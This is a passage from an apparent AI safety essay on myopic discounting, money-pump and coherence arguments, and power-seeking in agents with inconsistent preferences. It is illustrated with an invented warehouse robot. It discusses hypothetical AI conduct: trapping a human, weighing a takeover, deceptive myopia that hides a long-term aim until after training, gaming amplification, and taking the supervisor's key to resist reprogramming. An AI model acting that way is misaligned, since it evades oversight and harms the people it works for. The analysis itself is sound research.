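Harris and Suo then checked whether the positions that gave one agent more POWER gave the other less. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54 at γ = 0.1 and −0.32 at γ = 0.99. In this maze, the short-sighted agents had more opposed interests than the far-sighted ones, though the shutdown example might lead us to expect the reverse. A short-sighted agent had the most POWER at a junction, where several cells are one step away, while a far-sighted agent had the most near the centre of the maze.

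In a second version, the agents could not occupy the same cell. The correlation was now −0.45 at both discount factors, having risen at one and fallen at the other. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, which gave them a shared interest in keeping apart. Among far-sighted agents, the AI had the most POWER where it could shut the human into a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo mention that signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they did not publish the data for intermediate values.

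We shouldn't read much into the correlations. They describe how the value of positions varies, not how often the AI blocks anybody, and Harris and Suo say their conclusions come from anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. But the corridor is a good reason not to assume that conflict falls steadily as γ is lowered. If such sudden changes are common, a test of agents with γ = 0.9 could miss a strategy that appears at 0.95.

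### What short sight costs in capability

A low discount factor changes which tasks are worth attempting without making the agent worse at the tasks it attempts. Suppose the robot can give up one parcel now to mend a conveyor that will deliver some extra parcels fifty minutes later. At γ = 0.99 per minute, two extra parcels are enough to justify the repair. At γ = 0.9, the robot would need 195. If the extra parcels arrived after two hundred minutes, it would need eight at γ = 0.99 and more than a billion at γ = 0.9.

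The same arithmetic applies to taking over the building's electricity supply. A low γ discourages all long projects, so designers who want the robot to mend conveyors can't use γ to make it look further ahead for that task alone. They could instead have someone else judge the long-term promise of each step and reward the agent immediately, as in a training method called MONA.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study what limits the loss from planning only a short way ahead when an agent has an accurate model of its environment. Some of the features they identify concern only the rewards, and others concern only how actions change the state. Either kind could matter. If all rewards are nearly equal, even a poor plan loses little, and if the agent can quickly undo any move, an early mistake does little harm.

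Researchers also disagree about how much myopia would reduce capability in practice. In the discussion of Evan Hubinger's post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, suggested that a model should instead penalise itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger agreed that myopia would greatly reduce the capability of a system that learns and pursues human values. But he argued that it could help in a scheme called amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. A far-sighted model might give the human blank answers, because a human without useful help would be easier to imitate later. A model that optimises only for matching the human's present answer would gain nothing by doing this.

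In a 2022 discussion of myopia, Carlsmith was more worried about demand. People and institutions have long-term goals and will want AI systems to run factories, manage companies and carry out scientific experiments. Short-sighted systems could do parts of this work, including writing long-term plans, while humans made the decisions. But Carlsmith expected competition to push people towards automating more of the process. If he is right, even a small loss of capability from short-sightedness matters, because a rival who accepts more risk can avoid it.

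### When a shorter horizon makes an agent better

All this assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that have to estimate this from limited data. It distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which is used to measure how well a policy actually performs, from the planning discount factor, $\gamma$, which the agent uses to decide what to do. The planning discount factor can be lower than the evaluation one.

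An agent with little data may base an elaborate plan on an accidental pattern. A shorter horizon leaves less room for such plans. At γ = 0, only one policy can be best, whatever the environment, provided no two actions in the same state tie for the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies can be best. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and the theorem of Jiang and colleagues implies that at least 256 of them can be best at some sufficiently high γ, as long as the agent can't get the maximum reward in every state.

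They prove that, with high probability, an agent loses no more than this by planning with an estimated model and a shorter horizon:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $N$ is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from planning with a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation, and it is zero when the two are equal. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. Its leading fraction grows a hundredfold as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, but the term as a whole shrinks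 as $N$ grows. The sum is therefore usually smallest at a middle value of γ, which rises with more data.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. If $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the first part alone is 90 times the highest reward, and no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated random environments with ten states and two actions and evaluated every policy at $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99. As they raised the planning discount factor, performance in the estimated model kept improving, but performance in the true environment improved at first and then got worse. When the agent had more data, performance in the true environment peaked at a higher discount factor.

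Results from robot-style control tasks fit this pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) presents a system that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible sequences of actions. In tests that varied only how many steps the planner looked ahead, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the standard setting, and planning took three to five times as much computation. Each extra step let the planner see further but also compounded the model's errors.

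These results don't support giving AI short-term aims. The agents in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues are judged by a long-term measure, and they do best on it when they plan over a shorter period. The best planning horizon gets longer as the agent's model of its environment improves, so a system that understands its environment well would lose this reason to look only a short way ahead.

### Three things called myopia

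"Myopia" can mean a discounted reward, training on short episodes, or a learned aim that concerns only the near future. The shutdown calculation is about aims, so its results apply to a trained system only if the system's learned aims discount later rewards as heavily as its γ does.

The discount is part of the score used in training. Suppose the robot learns to pack shelves with γ = 0.9 per minute. It might end up wanting as many packed shelves as possible in the next ten minutes, or over the life of the warehouse. If steady packing is the best way to achieve either aim in the training warehouse, both earn the same score, so training doesn't favor either one. The two aims lead to different behavior if the robot can spend half an hour building a faster packing arm. A robot with the long-term aim would build the arm and lose discounted reward, so training would push against that aim, but only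 if the opportunity arises during training.

Training on short episodes cuts off all reward after a fixed time. If each episode lasts ten minutes, nothing the robot does can earn it a reward in the eleventh, so it has no direct incentive to give up reward within the episode for something later. But the robot also never gets half an hour to build the packing arm, so a long-term aim might not reduce its reward during training and might go unnoticed. Once the robot is at work and runs all day, it may start building the arm.

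A sufficiently informed system could also hide its aim. If it wants something that it can get only after training, it has a reason to behave short-sightedly until then. Hubinger warned that a competitive model might be "deceptively myopic" unless designers have some guarantee that its aim is truly short-term. Carlsmith also thought that ordinary training might fail to produce short-term aims, especially if it rewarded tasks with many sequential steps. But he suggested that it may be easier to instil and check whether an aim is short-term than to instil and check its exact content, because being short-term is a fairly coarse property.

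A system that simulates only a few steps ahead can still take long-term goals into account. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that does this by adding a learned estimate of how much reward will follow the simulated steps. In one navigation task, looking five steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead, but looking nine steps ahead gave no lasting improvement over five. Someone who saw only the short simulations might wrongly conclude that the system ignored what happened later.

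### How much can happen within a short horizon?

Designers may succeed in giving an agent a short-term aim, but Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Hubinger's post that a short horizon limits how long an agent will wait, not what it can do in that time. He wrote that a system that cared only about the next second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the following half second. He asked how short a horizon would have to be to rule this out.

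We can test the objection with the shutdown example. At γ = 0.9, a robot that needs fifty steps to reach the nine docks has a 0.50 chance of preferring to go on. If a more capable version needs five steps, the chance is 0.74, and if it needs one, the chance is 0.86. The chance rises even though γ stays the same, because a robot that reaches the docks sooner discounts them less. A horizon that is short enough for one system may therefore be too long for its successor, and shortening it again would rule out additional useful work.

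But the objection holds only if the agent can both gain power and benefit from it within its horizon. Charging batteries, moving forklifts across a warehouse and persuading people all take time, however fast the agent thinks. These delays may protect us from a warehouse robot with a ten-minute horizon, but they help much less against software that can copy itself or break into other computers in seconds, especially if extra computing power would help with its current task. Carlsmith also thought that very capable systems could do great harm in a short time, though he expected short-sighted agents to be more willing to give up power once they had finished with it.

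Whether a horizon counts as short also depends on how time is measured. The robot's ten-minute horizon at γ = 0.9 would be ten seconds if each step lasted a second instead of a minute. If designers fix the horizon in minutes and then speed up the agent, it can do more within the same horizon. Carlsmith also mentions that an AI might find ways to stop and restart its internal clock, changing how much time it counts as having passed.

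Demski thought that designers should generally try to make a system want the right things. He compared altering its utility function to keep it out of trouble with locking it in a box, since both require designers to predict how something more intelligent than they are will deal with an obstacle. Turner thought it was too early to give up. He replied that the difficulty of specifying a good goal is separate from the question of why a slightly wrong goal leads to catastrophe, and that people might come to understand why this happens well enough to prevent it.

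Myopia can even make a dangerous act more attractive if the reward comes quickly and the punishment comes late. In the invented example based on Carlsmith's conditions, the robot kept working because ordinary work was worth 10 and an attempt to take control was worth only 5, partly because of the possible punishment of −60. Suppose the punishment would arrive twenty minutes later but everything else still happens at once. At γ = 0.9 per minute, the punishment counts as about −7 and the attempt is worth 50 − 4 − 15 = 31, so the short-sighted robot would try to take control.

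## What does inconsistency cost an agent, and does the cost push it towards consistency?

The robot with circular preferences prefers dock A to dock B, dock B to dock C, and dock C to dock A. Suppose its parcels are at A, and a trader offers to move them to C in return for 1 unit of battery charge. The robot prefers C, so it accepts. It then gives up 1 unit for a move from C to B, and another for a move from B to A. The parcels are back at A and the robot has lost 3 units, so after ten rounds it would have lost 30. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together return it to where it started with less money (here, less charge).

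The size of the loss depends on how much the robot would give up to act on each preference. If it would give up only a tenth of a unit for each move, it loses 0.3 units per round. If it would give up nothing, the pump doesn't work. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rules out this case by assuming that a rational agent that prefers one thing to another will give up at least some tiny amount to get the thing it prefers.

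### Does it help to look ahead?

The robot loses because it considers each offer as if no others will follow. If it knows that three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series, it can reason backwards. Once the parcels were at B, it would pay to move them to A. Moving them from C to B would therefore lead to A, and the robot prefers C to A, so it would refuse that move. Since the parcels will stay at C, the robot accepts the first offer, which moves them there, and refuses the second. It has spent 1 unit to get a dock it prefers to the original one.

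If we add a fourth offer, another move from A to C, the robot refuses the first offer. It would accept the fourth, so it would refuse the third, from B to A, and would therefore accept the second, from C to B. Accepting the first offer would then leave the parcels at B, which the robot likes less than A, so it keeps them at A and pays nothing.

A persistent trader can still exploit an agent that looks ahead. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a pump that works on such agents because the trader doesn't give up after a refusal. Gustafsson works through a version in which the trader makes three offers in all, repeating any that the agent refuses. If our robot refuses the first offer to move to C, it will get the offer again, accept it and go on to B. If it accepts at once, it will go all the way around to A. Accepting at once costs one unit more, but the robot prefers A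 to B by more than that, so it does so and loses 3 units after all.

This reasoning assumes that the robot would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call such an assumption implausible, and Gustafsson's book describes a pump that avoids it. The trader first asks for 1 unit to leave the parcels at A and go away. If the robot refuses, the trader offers to move the parcels to B for free, and if it refuses again, to C for free. The robot can work out that it would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A, and would therefore accept the offer before it, because it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B. The robot prefers A with one unit less to B, so it pays to keep the parcels at A, though it could have kept them there for free by refusing every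 offer. In a longer version, the agent pays more than a million dollars.

An agent could escape a money pump by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to that. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit such an agent, but he argues that rationality doesn't require this kind of resolve. Gustafsson also rejects resolve as a defence of circular preferences. Both are asking what a rational agent ought to prefer, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that money pumps are likely to arise or that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. Predicting what an AI will do therefore requires a further argument.

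### The coherence argument

Some AI safety researchers have used money pumps to make such a prediction. Their argument, which goes back to Omohundro and to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, runs as follows:

- Sufficiently capable AI agents will avoid sure losses, such as those from a money pump.
- Only agents that maximise expected utility avoid all such losses.
- So sufficiently capable AI agents will maximise expected utility.

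If this is right, inconsistent preferences offer no lasting protection, because an AI capable enough to be dangerous would no longer have them.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem proves that only expected-utility maximisers avoid sure losses. He reviews the theorems that other writers had cited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to four conditions on preferences, and Leonard Savage's theorem is similar. Neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, which must follow the laws of probability. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that if no alternative to a policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, then the policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the theorem applies only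 to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley thinks the mistaken claim began with a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

That leaves money pumps, which aren't theorems because they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley focuses on completeness, and the robot that has no ranking between clearing the fire exit and finishing an urgent order illustrates his argument. Suppose it is about to clear the exit when someone offers it the order instead. It has no reason to refuse. Then someone offers to let it switch back to the exit if it gives up one parcel. If it still has no preference between the order and the exit with one parcel fewer, it has no reason to refuse this either. It could end up clearing the exit with one parcel fewer than if it had never switched.

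But its preferences don't push it into the loss, because refusing either swap would satisfy its preferences just as well. Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the fire exit, the robot would stay with the order rather than lose a parcel to take the exit back.

Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade an option because it was worse than something the agent had turned down, and the only other option was even worse. Then every remaining option would be worse than the one the agent had turned down. An agent that looked ahead would have foreseen this and wouldn't have turned that option down.

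Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which incomplete preferences force the agent into a loss. It assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI would need a different assumption, namely that capable systems will in fact ignore the options they have given up. A system that follows Thornley's rule takes those options into account, and has a good reason to do so.

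Not every simple rule works as well. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had proposed that an agent with missing preferences should swap only for something it strictly prefers. This rule protects the robot from the pump above. But if the second offer were the fire exit *plus* a parcel, the robot would never receive that offer, because it would already have refused the urgent order.

Thornley's rule has a drawback for an agent with circular preferences. In the pump where the trader asks for a fee to go away, the robot could refuse both the fee and B. The rule would then forbid C, since C is worse than the rejected B. The robot would keep A without paying, but only by passing up C, which it prefers to A. So missing preferences may do a capable agent no harm, while circular ones expose it to losses that it can escape only by overruling one of its own preferences.

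In the discussion under Thornley's post, one commenter said the title was wrong because the cited theorems do concern coherence. The commenter also doubted that many people believed the strong conclusion. A very powerful AI might violate the conditions over one trivial matter that never came up, and it would be no less dangerous. Thornley replied that he was denying even the weak claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would accept a sure loss in at least *some* situation. The commenter also challenged him to describe a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. Thornley later proposed incomplete preferences as a way to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown.

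### Would a capable AI avoid sure losses?

The coherence argument also depends on the premise that capable AI agents won't accept sure losses. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, presents the case for this premise. Developers work hard to make systems competent, keep the systems that do well and drop the rest, and will increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should remove that weakness.

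Bales doubts that the effort would go so far. Company boards face fierce competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director is consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Democracies can cycle in a similar way as one government replaces another. Boards and democracies have both survived, which suggests that the cycles do little harm in practice or that the benefits of these arrangements outweigh the harm.

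He then compares the benefits and costs of becoming immune to money pumps. An agent gains nothing from immunity to a trick that nobody will play on it. An exploiter can run a money pump only if they know about the agent's circular preference and have the right goods to trade. They can also use lies, threats or better information, which work even on perfectly consistent agents. For example, a swindler who wanted the robot's battery charge might find it easier to sell the robot a faulty charger than to run a money pump.

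Immunity also takes effort that could go into something else, such as learning to spot faulty chargers. And if an agent distinguishes between many possible situations, working out which option maximises expected utility can take an impractical amount of computation. Bales notes that the agent could simplify its picture of the world or settle for an approximation, so he doesn't think this rules out near-consistency, but even an approximation takes effort.

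An AI with circular preferences faces a further disadvantage if it helps to train its successor. Suppose our robot could build a consistent robot that ranks dock A above B and B above C. The new robot would sometimes spend charge to move parcels from C to A. The old robot prefers C to A, so it would see this as spending charge to make things worse. An inconsistent AI may therefore have a reason not to pass its work on to a consistent one.

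Bales also notes that nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity, a condition that stops an agent from treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Suppose a robot would pay 1 unit to avoid any risk of fire, however small. That violates continuity, but each payment buys something the robot wants, so it isn't a sure loss. Bales suspects, but doesn't argue, that a money pump for completeness does succeed for his purpose of modelling how an AI will behave.

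He ends with a weaker prediction, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems *towards* behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations they often meet and where real losses are likely. The strength of this push depends on how much they lose by being inconsistent.

### What inconsistency costs people

Economists have measured this cost in human shoppers. Suppose a household buys basket X for $100 one month, when basket Y would have cost $90. In another month, it buys Y for $100, when X would have cost $94. Each time, it passed up a cheaper basket that it chose in the other month. No fixed utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases.

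One way to measure this contradiction is to imagine a trader who exploits it. The trader buys each basket in the month when it is cheap, for $90 and $94, and sells it to the household in the month when the household wants it, for $100 each. The profit is $16, or 8 per cent of the $200 the household spends. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced this percentage as the *money pump index*.

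Afriat's efficiency index, an older measure, includes a margin of error. A cheaper basket does not count against the household if buying it would have saved no more than a certain share of the spending. Here a margin of 6 per cent is enough to excuse the second purchase and remove the contradiction, so the index is 0.94 (1 minus 0.06). For a pair of purchases like this, the index depends only on the smaller of the two gaps, whereas the money pump index adds them up.

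Echenique and colleagues applied both measures to the food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once. The typical money pump index was about 6 per cent, which would be $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. The median shortfall on Afriat's index was about 2.4 per cent for contradictions between two periods.

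The 6 per cent is the size of a typical contradiction, not the share of its budget a household regularly loses. Of the 325 possible pairs of the 26 periods, the median number that were contradictory was two. The real inconsistency may be smaller still. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, which didn't include coupons, and they couldn't rule out that such pricing errors explained every contradiction. But their test had little power to detect disorderly choices. When they simulated 494 households that chose at random, only three or four contradicted themselves.

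*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) measures lost utility by finding the utility function that best fits a consumer's choices and adding up the utility that those choices still lose. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues had people divide tokens between two accounts in 25 rounds, with a computer picking the range of possible divisions at random each time. People who were one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. Consistency may help people to build wealth, but something else may contribute to both.

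### What this means for capability

None of these studies involved an AI, and mistakes in a supermarket usually have small consequences. Still, the studies show that an agent can have inconsistent preferences and lose only a little. An AI that wasted 6 per cent of its budget on contradictory decisions would be somewhat less capable, but it could still be very capable.

The loss depends mainly on what the inconsistency concerns and how often it affects the agent's choices. Suppose the robot's preferences are circular only among three brands of packing tape. It might waste a few minutes a week changing rolls, but otherwise deliver as many parcels as a consistent robot. If its preferences among the docks are circular and it can move the parcels as often as it likes, it may deliver nothing. This can happen without a trader to exploit it, because the robot can keep moving the parcels from dock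 to dock on its own. The losses differ greatly even though both robots violate the same condition of expected utility theory.

The inconsistencies that survive in a working system are likely to be minor, like the packing tape. Developers who saw a robot hauling parcels in circles would fix it or scrap it, but they might not notice an inconsistency that wasted a few minutes a week, or think it worth fixing. This selection makes it less likely that we can rely on leftover inconsistency to weaken a deployed AI.

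### Would inconsistency last?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that these losses could make AI systems more consistent in several ways. An agent may have a reason to repair its own preferences, its designers may have a reason to repair them, and inconsistent agents may lose out to consistent ones.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, can't attend the morning classes, and gets less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant prefers saving money to wasting it and can see what it has done, it has a reason to change how it weighs price against benefits. Its maker and its user have the same reason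 to change it.

An agent with a reason to become consistent won't necessarily do so. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Grace) lists conditions that an agent would have to meet to correct itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, which it might not do. The robot that lost 3 units going around the docks approved of every step, so it could conclude either that its preferences need fixing or that the three improvements were worth 3 units.

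Inconsistencies can also be hard to detect. The households' 26 shopping periods could form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those involving up to four periods. In a comment on that paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding the mean or median money pump index is computationally hard for large data sets. An agent with a record of its choices could quickly check whether they contain any contradiction, but finding the inconsistencies that cost it most could take much longer.

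### Consistent about what?

Even if AI systems did become consistent, that might not make them *goal-directed*, in the sense of reliably acting to bring about certain outcomes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that consistency alone doesn't imply goal-directedness. Grace restates his argument with the example of a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We can give it a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching exactly as it does and 0 to everything else. It then maximises expected utility perfectly, but it doesn't gather resources or threaten anybody. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

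An agent that appears to be money-pumped may also have consistent preferences. Bales describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Like the robot that wants its parcels at a different dock each day, this agent may have a single aim that depends on the time. If so, it paid three pennies and got what it wanted. Bales concludes that the coherence argument is informative only if we already know a good deal about which goals AI systems are likely to have.

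Grace agrees that any behaviour *could* come from a consistent agent, but she thinks it is more useful to ask which behaviour becomes more likely as agents become more consistent. The answer depends on what goes on inside them. She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Once the second couple settle their disagreement, they will probably drive off. Similarly, a twitching creature that really has conflicting aims may stop twitching once it resolves them.

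She expects an agent that becomes more consistent to stay close to its original preferences. If it is unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. It would then waste less and pursue the same things more effectively. Our robot would probably become consistent by settling on one dock and taking all its parcels there. That would make it more capable and give it a steadier reason to stay switched on.

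Grace is much less sure how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and haven't done so. The AI Impacts page says the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace also cautions against inferring too much from humans, since well-designed computers have done things that took people a very long time to evolve. Nobody can yet calculate the strength of the pressure from theory, and finding out whether larger language models are more consistent requires measurement.

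### The case that minds have no single goal

A more radical doubt is that capable minds may not be heading towards a single utility function at all. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod argues that neither humans nor other animals have a fixed overall goal, and that large neural networks probably won't either. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but that didn't become their only aim. They developed fear, and came to value play and friendship for their own sake. Which values guide them depends on the situation.

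On this view, training similarly strengthens whatever computations have led to high scores in the past. The result is a collection of influences on behaviour, each active only in some contexts. The idea comes from *shard theory*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form. DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments that show whether systems become more consistent as they grow.

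One commenter suggested a middle position, in which an agent made of many such influences will tend to stop them from interfering with one another, at least where it cares a great deal about the result. But it may not want to replace them all with one utility function, because that would mean giving up some of what it currently values. DragonGod made the point by asking whether you would take a pill that turned you into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Most people would probably refuse, even if they knew it would end their inconsistencies.

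Another commenter replied that agents which refuse the pill might still build a maximiser. People are building new kinds of AI now, and a designer could place almost any system inside a program that scores plans and picks the best one. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly, that people can only search for one by training, and that training doesn't produce maximisers. The commenter thought this might change within a few years, especially with help from AI. Bales's point about successors applies here, since an AI with mixed values would lose something by handing control to a machine that pursues only one of them. But people and AI systems have often built things that worked against their own interests, and a competitor with fewer scruples might build the maximiser anyway.

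An agent could become consistent about some things without developing a single overall goal. Grace expects competition to favour agents that are consistent about the resources they need to survive, and Bales expects the pressure towards consistency to be strongest where an agent often faces real losses. Charge, money and computing power fit both descriptions, because an agent uses them for nearly everything it does and can easily count what it has lost. An AI could therefore learn to manage them consistently while its preferences among the docks remained circular.

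## Does an agent whose preferences conflict or keep changing still seek power?

The proof by Turner and colleagues covers an agent that has one fixed reward function and pursues it perfectly. An agent with circular, conflicting or changing preferences fails to meet at least one of those conditions. The conclusion changes little if the agent pursues its goal imperfectly, but it changes much more if the agent has no fixed goal, which can make a lasting grab for power either less or more likely.

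### Choosing without maximising

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that choose by other rules. They simplify Pac-Man to three endings: death by a ghost, a cherry, or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six, as in the earlier count with two docks. An agent that minimises utility also survives in four.

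A noisy agent picks each ending with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the ending's utility and $T$, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. At $T = 1$, it survives more than 99 per cent of the time in four of the six arrangements and less than 1 per cent in the other two. At $T = 20$, it is more likely to live than die in all six, even when death has the highest utility. Its chance of survival, averaged over the arrangements, is two thirds at any temperature, because there are two ways to live and one way to die.

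A *satisficing* agent accepts anything good enough. With a threshold of 3, it picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. It always survives when death is the ending worth 0, and survives half the time otherwise, so its chance of survival again averages two thirds. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for an agent that picks the best of a few randomly chosen options and one that picks at random from the top fraction of its options.

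Under all these rules, changing the utilities can change where the agent ends up. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed reshuffle of its settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. In Pac-Man, swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple does this. The two swaps never produce the same arrangement of utilities, so each arrangement that favours death can be matched with two that favour survival, without any overlap between matches.

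In general, if there are $n$ such reshuffles and their results never coincide, at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. For a robot that could switch itself off or go to any of nine docks, at least nine times as many settings would favour the docks as favour switching off. The earlier theorem showed only that at least as many settings favour the second set. The new result holds for any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities.

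A robot with circular preferences has no expected utilities, but we can do a similar count for it. Suppose it prefers dock A to B, B to C and C to A, likes all three better than being off, and picks at random among the docks. If we shuffle the labels on the four outcomes, being off is at the bottom a quarter of the time, and the robot always stays on. The rest of the time, being off is part of the circle, and the robot picks it one time in three. Staying on is more likely than being off under every relabelling, so circular preferences don't remove the robot's tendency to stay on.

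Some rules lack the tendency. A robot that always switches itself off when told to, whatever its utilities, isn't retargetable. Ignoring the utilities isn't enough, though, since an agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random still survives two times in three. An agent that lacks the skill to reach the alternatives isn't retargetable either. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can reach three more rooms and can end the game with either a key from the first room or a sword from a later one. It stays in the first room when the key is worth more, but swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods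 will generally be more retargetable. If so, damage that makes an agent incompetent will make it both less power-seeking and less useful.

Thorstad's objection to counting applies here too, because the theorem doesn't establish which settings training makes likely. The result also depends on whether the rule chooses final outcomes or single actions. Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rule picks among final outcomes, the player will usually climb down, since most outcomes require it. If the rule picks among immediate actions, the player will usually take one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

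An agent whose aims change partway through can end up like the second driver. The theorem assumes that the settings stay the same while the agent acts on its choice. The informal argument for self-preservation, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates, makes a similar assumption. If the agent will have a different goal tomorrow, surviving until then may do little for the goal it has today.

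### Plans that the agent will abandon

An agent's preferences can change in a predictable way simply because time passes. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, which economists and psychologists often use to describe human impatience, a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away has the value

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ measures the agent's impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, and the robot can either deliver 60 parcels on day 9 or hold them back and deliver 100 on day 10. On day 0, the 100 parcels are worth 100/11, or 9.1, and the 60 are worth 60/10, or 6.0, so the robot plans to wait. On day 9, the 60 parcels are worth their full 60, but the 100 are still a day away and worth only 50. The robot now prefers the 60, although it has learned nothing new.

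This can't happen with a fixed discount factor. A robot with γ above 0.6 per day always prefers the 100 parcels, and one with γ below 0.6 always prefers the 60.

A *naive* agent doesn't expect its preferences to change. It may spend nine days preparing for the large delivery and then abandon it for the small one. This makes it somewhat less capable, and it can also stop the agent from seizing power. Suppose taking control of the warehouse requires 10 units of effort on the day and brings a benefit of 21 the day after. Doing it today is worth −10 + 21/2 = 0.5. Doing it tomorrow is worth −10/2 + 21/3 = 2. The robot therefore plans to do it tomorrow, but each day it makes the same comparison and puts it off again, so it never takes control.

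If the robot realised that putting the plan off once meant putting it off forever, it would be choosing between 0.5 and nothing, so it would act today. An agent with inconsistent preferences can therefore still carry out a dangerous plan, provided it understands its own inconsistency, which a more capable agent is more likely to do.

An agent that foresees the change can also *bind* itself by acting now to limit what it can do later. On day 0, the robot would sacrifice up to 3.1 units (9.1 minus 6.0) to make sure it couldn't deliver the 60 parcels on day 9, which it might do by locking the parcels in a cage and throwing away the key.

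Locking the cage lowers the robot's power by the formal measure of Turner and colleagues, because it leaves fewer futures open. But it gives the day-0 robot more control over what happens on day 9. If the supervisor also has a key, the robot can ask for it on day 9, so the day-0 robot has a reason to take that key first. For a longer plan, it may also have a reason to prevent people from reprogramming it.

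The robot could also bind itself by giving its only key to the supervisor and asking her to keep it until day 10, which would leave her with more control than before. Binding can also help an agent deal with others. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then find it easier to make deals with it. That agent can no longer cheat, but it may gain much more from the deals.

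### Redrawing the aims at every step

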